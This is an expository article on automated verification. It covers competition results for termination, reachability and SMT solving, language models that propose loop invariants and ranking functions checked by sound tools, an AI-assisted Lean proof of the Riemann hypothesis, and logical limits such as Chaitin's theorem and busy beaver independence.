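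These rules heavily penalize bug finders that accept some false alarms. Facebook's Infer scored −131,447 in reachability, the category for checking whether a program can reach a marked error. SV-COMP (2026) also scores smaller groups of tasks. Infer's score in one group, Hardness, implies about 6,500 false alarms on 6,789 programs, all of them correct.

### The results for 2026

The table shows the winner of each main category. "Software systems" contains code from real projects, such as Linux device drivers, and covers several properties.

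| Category | Winner | Tasks | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 4,145 | 3,834 (92%) | 11 | 2 |
| Termination | PROTON | 2,146 | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 |
| Integer overflow | UParalizer | 8,218 | 6,700 (82%) | 22 | 0 |
| Concurrency | Deagle | 3,124 | 2,513 (80%) | 19 | 4 |
| Java | JBMC | 1,731 | 1,033 (60%) | 315 | 14 |
| Reachability | CPAchecker | 14,375 | 8,053 (56%) | 365 | 2 |
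| Software systems | Mopsa | 4,394 | 1,920 (44%) | 28 | 0 |

PROTON made one mistake, which was a false alarm and not a wrong proof. Including the unconfirmed answers, it was right on 1,942 termination tasks and gave no answer on 203. So at most 204 of these tasks, the 203 plus the false alarm, went unsolved by all the tools. The number is probably lower because other tools may have solved some of them.

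PROTON did much worse on real systems. The organisers classify 215 termination tasks about Linux drivers as software systems tasks, and PROTON scored 37 of the 257 possible points on these. UAutomizer, the runner-up in termination, scored 201.

In reachability, the tools gave more correct answers than the confirmed count shows. ESBMC-kind, which came second, gave 9,729 correct answers, 1,311 more than CPAchecker, but validators did not confirm 2,456 of them. A year earlier, validators did not confirm only 599 of its answers. Between the two years, the organisers cut the time for checking a proof from 15 minutes to 5 and largely dropped an older witness format, which may explain part of the increase.

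The success rates also depend heavily on which programs are in the set. Of the 4,145 memory-safety tasks, 3,271 come from Juliet, a collection of small test programs with planted errors, along with corrected versions of those programs. CPAchecker, which came second in this category, solved all the Juliet tasks, but only 543 (62%) of the other 874.

Some real code is too hard for nearly all the tools. One group of 836 tasks concerns Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from each other on a server. The best score was 71 out of a possible 1,014. For overflow errors in BusyBox, a collection of Unix command-line programs, the best score was 14 out of 100.

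### What a known verdict implies

Every task has an expected verdict, so somebody apparently knew the answer before the tools ran. If so, a tool fails because of limits in its methods, time or memory, not because the question is impossible to answer. How far this holds depends on where the verdicts come from.

Anyone can contribute a task, with its expected verdict, to SV-COMP's public collection. Before the contest, the organisers run the tools repeatedly and share the results, and participants can report tasks that seem wrong. They can challenge tasks again after the final run. Tasks that have to be changed after the collection is frozen don't count towards the scores. In 2026, 121 tasks about C programs were excluded for this reason.

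This process is good at exposing a wrong expected verdict when several tools agree on a different one. The expected verdicts for tasks that no tool can solve have been tested the least, because there is no answer to compare them with.

People who contribute test problems sometimes make mistakes. In 2026, Jörg Endrullis submitted 30 new rewriting systems to termCOMP, a yearly contest for termination provers. All were meant to run forever without repeating a simple loop, but the tools found loops in four of them and proved that a fifth always stops, and checking programs certified all five results (Frohn 2026, *termCOMP ’26*). The systems may have been written down incorrectly, since some of the new examples also had syntax errors.

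The C collection has 11,835 tasks in which the property fails. CPAchecker solved 7,668 of these, more than the other two medallists, and gave unconfirmed correct answers on another 454. That leaves 3,713 errors it did not find. At most 973 of them involve programs that fail to terminate. Each of the other 2,740 or more has a finite run that demonstrates the error. If the verdicts are right, a long enough search would find that run, so undecidability cannot explain these failures.

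No general search is certain to find a proof for every correct program. For programs with a fixed amount of memory, though, the only obstacle in principle is the number of states they can be in.

### When another tool succeeds

If one tool solves a task on which another fails, existing methods can solve that task. This evidence doesn't depend only on the contributor's verdict.

VeriAbsL's developers no longer take part in the competition, so it cannot win a medal, but the organisers still run it. In 2026 it scored 14,404 in reachability, against 12,866 for CPAchecker, the official winner. About 60% of the difference comes from programs that use arrays, where VeriAbsL scored 449 of 741 possible points and CPAchecker scored 59. But CPAchecker did better on models of hardware, with 327 points against 160.

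The same happens when tools check whether programs terminate. On programs that build linked data structures in memory, PROTON scored 352 of 390 points, UAutomizer 168 and CPAchecker 5. Most of CPAchecker's failures in this group therefore came from its choice of methods.

More processor time would probably help less than a better method. The termination tasks that PROTON solved took it about 45 seconds on average, and the reachability tasks that CPAchecker solved took just over a minute. Both averages are far below the 15-minute limit, but they are weak evidence because some tasks may have only just finished in time.

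Results on a single formula show the effect of a better solver more directly. According to SMT-LIB, a public collection of test formulas, OpenSMT failed to solve the formula within 900 seconds in 2009, but a new version solved it in 377 seconds in 2010. Faster computers are unlikely to be the reason, because the same version of Z3 took 5.2 seconds on it in 2009 and 6.6 seconds in 2010.

Some failures are unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. At termCOMP 2026, checking programs rejected many proofs by the prover Matchbox, and Frohn suspects that the system stopped Matchbox while it was still printing them. Another tool, MuVal, produced 94 errors on C programs after a last-minute update.

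### Formulas with and without quantifiers

Undecidability is a more plausible obstacle in SMT-COMP, the yearly contest for SMT solvers. Formulas about unspecified functions become undecidable when they contain quantifiers, and solvers do much worse on them. *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) has 3,821 formulas without quantifiers, and Yices2 solved all of them in less than half a second each on average. *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) has 4,426 formulas with quantifiers. The best solver, cvc5, solved 1,714 of them, or 39%, and reached the 20-minute limit on all the others.

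Other groups follow the same pattern. Quantifier-free formulas about arrays of fixed-size numbers are decidable, and SMT-COMP (2025) reports that Bitwuzla solved 7,555 of 7,574. The results are worst when formulas combine quantifiers with multiplication of unknown numbers. In SMT-COMP's *AUFNIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), the top solver, cvc5, solved only 53 of 300 and timed out on 245 of the other 247.

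However, a timeout doesn't show whether undecidability played a part. For formulas about unspecified functions, it could have done so only if the formula has a solution, because a complete proof search eventually refutes any formula that has none. cvc5 showed that 502 of the formulas with quantifiers have solutions and that 1,212 have none. The timeouts don't show how many of the other 2,712 have solutions. The number that no solver could solve may also be smaller than 2,712, since another solver could have succeeded where cvc5 failed.

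Solvers sometimes stop without an answer on formulas with quantifiers, even when time remains. SMT-COMP's *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) adds the fixed-size numbers that computers use. In that track, cvc5 solved 5,168 of 8,931 formulas and ran out of time on 2,697. It stopped before the time limit without an answer on the other 1,066, so extra time alone would not have helped.

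### Are the tools improving?

The number of solved tasks doesn't directly measure how much the tools leave unsolved, because the set of tasks changes every year. Between 2025 and 2026, the reachability category grew from 11,268 tasks to 14,375. CPAchecker won the category in both years. It solved 1,400 more tasks in 2026, but the share it solved fell from 59% to 56%.

The software systems category changed even more. Its group about Intel's TDX module grew from 146 tasks to 836, while the category grew by only 65, so hundreds of other tasks must have dropped out. Mopsa solved 1,920 tasks, down from 2,212 in 2025, yet its score rose from 2,086 to 2,746. This is possible because a group of 27 tasks counts as much towards the category score as a group of 2,318.

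Inactive tools are a better comparison because they presumably run in the same version every year. Changes in their scores therefore mostly reflect changes in the tasks and rules. The table compares two winners with inactive tools, using 2025 scores from Beyer and Strejček's *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025).

| Share of the maximum score | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
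| Termination: PROTON | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Termination: CBMC (inactive) | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| Reachability: CPAchecker | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Reachability: VeriAbsL (inactive) | 62.8% | 61.7% |

In termination, neither share changed much, so there is no sign that the best tool improved. In reachability, CPAchecker fell slightly further behind VeriAbsL. The new witness rules may have contributed, because inactive tools could still use the older proof format. Mopsa's higher score in software systems is doubtful evidence of progress, since CBMC's score there also rose, from −2,586 to −1,690.

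A single year may be too short to show much progress. CASC, the yearly contest for automated theorem provers, has long included an old prover as a fixed reference for judging progress. This was first Otter, which McCune had used to check the Robbins proof, and later Prover9, according to Sutcliffe and Urban in *The CADE-25 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*.

CASC's results show large differences between provers of different generations and small ones between successive versions of the same prover. TPTP, the problem library behind the contest, lists the results for 500 problems in higher-order logic, where "for all" can also range over functions and properties. In 2023 Vampire 4.8 solved 452, and the much older LEO-II solved 58. Duper 1.0, a newer prover, solved only 36, so age isn't the only factor. Two successive versions of Zipperposition solved 438 and 440 of the same problems.

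A new version can even do slightly worse than the last. In one group of 100 problems in 2025, Vampire 5.0 solved 87 and Vampire 4.9 solved 88, according to TPTP. Vampire won every category in July 2026 for the second year running, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). But a win only shows that a prover beat its rivals, not that it solved more problems than the year before.

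### New proofs at termCOMP

termCOMP's organisers report progress more directly, by counting new proofs, apparently those for problems that no tool had settled in earlier contests. In 2026 most of them came from string rewriting, which is term rewriting applied to strings of letters. MnM, a termination prover for such systems, found 131 new proofs. Three other tools found 9, 4 and 3.

All 131 proofs were for problems that Reinis Cirpons submitted in 2025. These problems had been available in only one earlier contest, so the proofs don't show that MnM can handle problems that have remained unsolved for many years. If Cirpons's problems resemble one another, a single improvement may have settled many of them.

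Elsewhere there was much less progress:

| Category | New proofs |
|---|---|
| String rewriting, standard | 131 by MnM, up to 16 by others |
| String rewriting, relative | 4 |
| Term rewriting, standard | 5 |
| Term rewriting, context-sensitive | 1 |
| Programs with integer variables | 5 |
| C programs | 1 |
| Term rewriting, innermost | None |
| Term rewriting, equational | None |
| Term rewriting, conditional | None |
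| Logic programs | None |

A tool can improve greatly while solving almost no problems that other tools couldn't already solve. On programs with integer variables, Golem gave 459 more answers than before, 309 that a program terminates and 150 that it doesn't. Other tools could already solve all but one of these problems.

Most of Endrullis's new examples remained unsolved. AProVE found two proofs that such systems run forever without a loop, but no checking program certified them. AProVE also gave one faulty termination proof. On one program with integer variables, the tools KoAT and VeryMax gave opposite answers, and the organisers could not determine which was wrong.

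## What do language models add?

A large language model can suggest a loop invariant, a ranking function or a whole proof, but its suggestions are often wrong. A sound checker can test each one, and as long as it checks the right claim, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer. Terminator already separates proposing from checking, but it can propose only linear ranking functions, while a language model can write any formula.

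This loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n, where n is a natural number:

    i := 0
    s := 0
    while i < n:
        i := i + 1
        s := s + i

Suppose we want to prove that 2s = n(n + 1) at the end, and a model suggests three loop invariants: i ≤ n, s ≤ 2i, and 2s = i(i + 1). All three are true at the start, and a few test runs with n up to 3 would not contradict any of them. The checker tests whether one more round preserves them:

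1. s ≤ 2i fails. If i = 3 and s = 6, the next round gives i = 4 and s = 10. The checker drops this suggestion.
2. i ≤ n passes, because a round begins only if i is less than n.
3. 2s = i(i + 1) passes. The round adds 2(i + 1) to the left side, and i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2).

When the loop ends, i ≥ n. Together with i ≤ n, this gives i = n, and the third statement becomes the claim. If the checker drops a suggestion that another one depends on, it drops the dependent one too and starts again, which can happen only finitely often.

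Neither intervals nor octagons can express the third invariant, because it multiplies i by itself. The multiplication also makes the invariant harder to check, since integer arithmetic with multiplication is undecidable. A solver may return "unknown" even when the model's suggestion is correct, and the tool then can't use that suggestion to complete the proof.

### Verdicts without proofs

A model can also answer directly, without giving a proof. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. About two-thirds of the programs stop on every input. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". They didn't have to prove a "terminates" answer, but for "does not terminate" they had to supply a witness (a graph that describes a path into an endless loop), which the verification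 tool UAutomizer checked.

Sultan and colleagues used the competition's scoring, which deducts 32 points for a wrong "terminates". To avoid such losses, they had each model answer every question 20 times and picked ten answers at random. If all the definite verdicts among the ten agreed, that verdict counted, and otherwise the answer was "unknown". They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores. The maximum score was 4,079.

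| Model or tool | Single answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3 | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

Voting helped the weaker models most because it turned many of their wrong verdicts into "unknown". Qwen3's answers differed between attempts on 23% of the tasks, compared with only 3% for GPT-5. But voting removes only the mistakes that vary between attempts, not those a model makes every time.

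GPT-5 was usually right when it reported that a program could run forever, but only 41% of these correct verdicts came with a valid witness. The rejected witnesses were all well-formed graphs, but they did not describe a real endless run, or at least UAutomizer could not confirm one. SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the share of valid witnesses might have been somewhat higher in the competition.

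GPT-5 made more mistakes on longer programs. The programs it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4,422 for those it correctly judged to terminate. Length may not be the cause, since long programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several threads at once, but almost never on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

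The tasks and their expected verdicts are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Sultan and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation for the scores. Their best evidence comes from a question whose answers were not online. For 40 short programs that can run forever, they asked for the exact condition on the inputs that makes this happen. One of the programs contains this loop:

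    while y > 0:
        if x < 0: y := −x − 1
        else: y := y − 1

CWM, an open model from Meta, correctly answered "x < −1 and y > 0". For example, if x starts at −3 and y at 1, y becomes 2 and stays there. Claude's first answer was right 87% of the time on these programs and 77% on 40 others whose conditions involve products or squares. The researchers wrote the correct conditions by hand and used Z3 to test whether the models' answers were equivalent to them.

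A checker could confirm CWM's answer without the handwritten answer, because the condition describes a recurrent set. If x is at most −2, each iteration sets y to at least 1 and doesn't change x, so the condition still holds and the loop continues. The "terminates" verdicts can't be checked this way. They are accurate predictions, but a user who needs certainty would still have to find a ranking function. The same is true of some of PROTON's verdicts, because, according to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON relies on "high-confidence" checks for termination when it finds no endless run.

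### Ranking functions that a tool can check

RAINFALL, the tool that Li and colleagues developed, makes the model supply the ranking function. It turns the task into filling gaps in a program, because language models have seen far more code than termination proofs. Here is the two-phase loop from the section on termination, with the model's additions marked by the numbers of the four gaps:

    (1) new1 := −y;  new2 := x
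    while x > 0:
        (2) old1 := new1;  old2 := new2
        x := x − y
        y := y + 1
        (3) new1 := −y;  new2 := x
        (4) assert that (new1, new2) has fallen correctly

The assertions in gap 4 require that (−y, x) meet the conditions for a two-phase ranking function in every round and that the loop end once x is negative.

RAINFALL then applies three checks. Li and colleagues illustrate each with a faulty attempt at this loop:

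1. **Is it still the same program?** RAINFALL removes the additions and compares the rest with the original. In one attempt, the model had changed x := x − y to x := x − 1. The function x is a valid ranking function for the altered loop, but this proves nothing about the original.
2. **Are all the conditions there?** Another attempt left out the requirement that x must fall in the second phase. Some endless loops would satisfy the remaining assertions.
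3. **Are the assertions always true?** UAutomizer tries to prove that no run violates them. One attempt used x − 2 instead of x. UAutomizer found that the loop still runs a round from x = 1 and y = 1, although −y and x − 2 are both negative already.

If a check fails, RAINFALL returns the program to the model with a description of the error. In one case, the description included the values x = 1 and y = 1. The model then replaced x − 2 with x, and this version passed all three checks. RAINFALL returns "unknown" after five failed revisions.

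Li and colleagues tested it on 358 C programs that all terminate, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Tool | Programs proved |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL and PROTON combined | 346 |
| RAINFALL | 333 |
| Loopy | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

Loopy, an earlier tool, prompts a language model for both loop invariants and ranking functions and uses the program verifier Frama-C to find the valid ones. If they all fail, Loopy prompts the model again without information about what went wrong. On five programs that RAINFALL solved, Frama-C rejected every ranking function that Loopy's model generated.

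RAINFALL's feedback made a modest difference. RAINFALL proved 302 programs on the first attempt and 31 more after revisions. In a separate test on 170 of the programs, it proved 161 with full feedback and 155 when the model was told only that its attempt had failed. The choice of model matters more. PROTON includes a small language model trained to suggest ranking functions, and this model proved only 15 of the 358 programs on its own.

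Some of the functions RAINFALL found were complicated, including one with four parts in lexicographic order. But the linear function N − x + 4 − 4z was enough to prove that one program terminates, which AProVE, UAutomizer and two other conventional tools had all failed to do. Linear functions are the simplest class, so these failures came from the tools' search or from their limits on time and memory.

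RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs in that separate test. For three of them, the model had found a correct ranking function, but UAutomizer needed more than the 60 seconds allowed. With a ten-minute limit and a second model, GPT-5.5, RAINFALL could prove that at least 167 of the programs terminate. PROTON could prove it for the other three, so existing methods were enough for all 170.

The test covered only programs with a single loop, and Li and colleagues assumed that numbers never grow too large for their variables. RAINFALL also cannot show that a program runs forever. Its test programs come from SV-COMP's public collection, so the models may have seen them in training, and the success rate could be lower on new programs. Having seen them wouldn't make any of the 333 proofs wrong, because the checks don't depend on where a suggestion came from.

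### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting problem

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can be the checker. Until recently, people had to spend months or years translating a difficult proof into Lean. In September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that nobody needs to write Lean code any more because AI can generate it. Anthropic had just produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which "hardly caused a stir".

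Two months later, AI helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1 and extends to all complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from a simple estimate.

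The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a particular program never halts. One way to see this uses a theorem that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002, building on work by Guy Robin. For a positive whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of its divisors, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the following inequality holds for every n:

    σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln(H)

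For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right side is about 28.32.

A program can look for a number that violates the inequality:

1. In round k, it takes each n from 1 to k.
2. It computes σ(n) exactly and the right side to k decimal places.
3. If σ(n) is certainly larger, even allowing for the rounding error, the program stops. Otherwise it continues, and after the last n it goes on to round k + 1.

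If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some n violates the inequality, and the program will find it once k is large enough. If the hypothesis is true, no such n exists and the program runs forever. As with Goldbach's conjecture, running the program longer could disprove the hypothesis but never prove it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis produced with Claude. The proof concerns the zeros of the zeta function, but combined with Lagarias's theorem it shows that the program above never halts. This settles an instance of the halting problem that had been open in one form or another for 167 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus pointed to a proof in about 2035.

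### Who did what?

Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on this account.

The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To bound the number of points of a certain kind, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at each of them many times over. For example, if the function is an ordinary polynomial of degree 100, it has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If every point is a root ten times over, there can be at most ten points.

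Derivatives show whether a root is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising choice of length, which is √X steps for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X.

Other AI work had come shortly before. Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. Anthropic had also described an earlier attempt in which Claude found a related result as a by-product but did not resolve the hypothesis.

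The finished proof has 17 million lines of Lean. To trust it without reading it, a reader must know that it proves the right statement, just as RAINFALL must check that the model has not altered the program. People had written that statement beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a project added the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the statement and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

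The communities certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the result. The checkers ran on an exported copy containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false result, assuming a sufficiently strong form of consistency for set theory.

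*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes many of these checks in detail. Sutherland ran them with the help of Claude Code. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the 175,187 compiled files one by one and accepted them all, though Sutherland had to raise its default step limit for five of them.

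These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but do little to explain why. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly.

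The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker result that only requires the real parts of all zeros to stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had already unpacked the AI's proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Work on explaining the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has also begun. The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

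## When does a reasoner need stronger axioms?

Lean accepts a statement only if it follows from Lean's axioms. If no proof from those axioms exists, only new axioms can help, however good the search is. A formal theory is a list of axioms together with rules of proof that a computer can check. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual theory of the natural numbers and includes proof by induction. ZFC is the standard theory of sets and covers almost all of today's mathematics. A theory is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true.

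No sound theory can prove "p never stops" for every program p that runs forever. If a theory T could, we could decide whether any program p stops:

1. Run p, and at the same time list all the proofs in T.
2. If p stops, answer "yes".
3. If a proof appears that p never stops, answer "no".

If a sound theory T, whose proofs a computer can list, could prove that each program that runs forever does so, we could decide whether any program halts. We would run the program while searching for a proof in T that it never stops. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, and the proof would be right because T is sound. But no algorithm can decide the halting problem, so some program runs forever without T being able to prove it. When a program does stop, even a weak theory can prove it, because a record of every step serves as the proof.

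*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a program, M, that runs forever although T cannot prove that it does. M searches the proofs in T and stops if it finds a proof that M never stops. If M stopped, T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, M never stops, and T has no proof of this because M would have found it. T cannot prove its own soundness, so it cannot use this argument.

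A simpler program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in T. It runs forever exactly when T is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this program runs forever.

### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses, written as bits, almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because short programs are far too few to print more than a tiny share of all million-bit strings.

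In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound theory T has a constant c such that T proves no statement of the form "K(s) > c". Suppose a program that searches for such a proof takes 10,000 bits, not counting the number c. If c is 11,000, we can write it in 14 bits, so the whole program takes 10,014 bits.

1. The program goes through all the proofs in T.
2. If it finds a proof that K(s) > 11,000 for some string s, it prints s and stops.
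3. In that case K(s) would be at most 10,014, because this program prints s.
4. But T is sound, so K(s) would also be more than 11,000. This is impossible, so T contains no such proof.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that c is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. If we toss a coin 100,100 times, the chance that the resulting sequence has a complexity of 100,000 or less is below 1 in 2^99. We can therefore be almost certain that its complexity is above 100,000, but neither PA nor ZFC can prove this.

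### Does the constant measure a theory's strength?

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) argued that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms used to prove it. He compared information to weight, saying that ten pounds of axioms could not produce a twenty-pound theorem. Many writers concluded that c depends on how much information a theory's axioms contain, and so measures the theory's strength.

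If information means Kolmogorov complexity, the claim that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms is false. Any theory of arithmetic proves n = n for every number n, and most very large numbers have no short description, so such a theorem can be far more complex than the axioms.

The constant itself is also a poor measure. Van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and set theory share the same constant. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and showed that the constant depends on how we encode programs. Raatikainen numbers all programs and defines K(s) as the smallest number of a program that prints s. One can then choose a numbering that makes the constant 0 for ZFC and every weaker theory:

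1. Take a program that searches ZFC for a proof that some s has a complexity above 0, and prints that s.
2. Give this program the number 0.
3. If it ever printed s, the complexity of s would be 0, contrary to the proof. So ZFC has no such proof.

In the other direction, we can give the first billion numbers to programs that obviously print nothing. Even a weak theory can then prove that every string has a complexity of at least a billion. These numberings are contrived, but Raatikainen notes that even numbering a machine's instructions in a different order can change the constant.

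The coding matters because it determines which programs are short. To prove that K(s) > c, a theory has to rule out every program of up to c bits, including those that run forever but that the theory can't prove run forever. According to Raatikainen, the smallest such program determines the constant. That claim is slightly too strong, because a theory may be able to prove that a program would print 0 if it ever stopped, which rules that program out for every s other than 0.

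A theory with long axioms can still be weak. Raatikainen's example is a huge, complicated list of equations of the form n = n, all of which follow from the single axiom "x = x for all x". Adding a few well-chosen facts about programs that never stop to a very weak theory can also raise its constant above that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, even though the expanded theory still proves hardly any of that mathematics.

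Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with another whole-number measure doesn't solve the problem. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, considers any measure under which no theory proves a heavier one. A contradictory theory proves everything, so it must be the heaviest, and a theory with no axioms must be the lightest. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between these weights, but there are infinitely many theories of increasing strength. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to defend part of Chaitin's interpretation in a much weaker form.

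Logicians usually compare theories by consistency strength instead. If T proves that U is consistent, T has greater consistency strength than U. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent, because it can construct the set of natural numbers and show that PA's axioms hold there. This comparison doesn't depend on how long the axioms are or how programs are coded.

### Goodstein sequences and the hydra

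Proof-theoretic ordinals measure a theory's strength by the termination arguments it can justify. Ordinals continue the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω·2, …, ω², …, ω^ω and so on. Like the natural numbers, they have no infinite descending sequences, so a ranking function can use them as values. The lexicographic pair (a, b) corresponds to the ordinal ω·a + b.

A Goodstein sequence can start at any natural number. We write the number in base 2, including the exponents, then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on until we reach 0. From 4, the sequence begins like this:

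| Base | Number | Written in that base | Base replaced with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The ordinals in the last column fall even while the numbers rise, because changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every Goodstein sequence therefore reaches 0, as Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. Starting from 3, this takes five steps. Starting from 4, the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

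Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove that each individual sequence stops, but not that all of them do. The obstacle is the ordinal ε₀, the smallest one above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen had shown that PA can justify ranking functions with values below any fixed ordinal smaller than ε₀, but not ones that need all the ordinals below ε₀. Logicians therefore call ε₀ the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA. Goodstein sequences need all the ordinals below ε₀ because larger starting numbers give taller towers of exponents. Stronger theories have larger proof-theoretic ordinals, but nobody has found a useful description of the one for ZFC.

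Kirby and Paris also invented the hydra game. A hydra is a tree, and its heads are the ends of its branches. In round n, Hercules cuts off one head. If the head was attached directly to the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the next node down from the one that held the head grows n copies of that node and everything still above it.

Suppose a hydra has one node above the root and one head above that node. If Hercules cuts off the head in round 1, the node becomes a head and one copy of it grows, so two more cuts finish the game. In round 1,000, the same cut would leave 1,001 heads. Hercules wins whichever heads he chooses, but Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove this, even when the claim is limited to strategies that a program can follow.

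Goodstein's theorem doesn't follow from PA even if we add every true statement of the form "program p never stops" as an axiom. Adding the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every string doesn't help either, since *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) shows that this gives the same theory.

### Small machines that PA or ZFC cannot settle

Another measure of a theory's strength is the largest n for which it can prove the value of S(n), the busy beaver function. Suppose an n-state machine searches for a contradiction in a sound theory T. If T could prove that S(n) = b, it could prove that the machine is still running after b steps and therefore never halts. T would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible, so T cannot prove the value of S(n).

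The smallest known machines of this kind, as of November 2026, are:

| Theory | States | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 192 | 16 November 2026 |
| ZFC | 215 | 21 October 2026 |
| ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals | 493 | 25 February 2026 |

Subtle cardinals are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The counts for ZFC and the stronger theory come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The 192-state machine searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative theory of sets. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an account of how a contributor found the machine with ChatGPT 6 Astra. New Foundations is stronger than PA, so PA cannot prove that the machine runs forever. ZFC can, because it proves that New Foundations is consistent.

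The state count for ZFC has fallen quickly. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states in 2016, and the record was 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 contributors reduced it to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 within ten days, the last three times with help from AI models. The contributors found more compact ways to write ZFC's axioms and the search. The 230-state machine, for example, uses a theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is and apparently has only one axiom scheme, as theHigherGeometer noted (2026).

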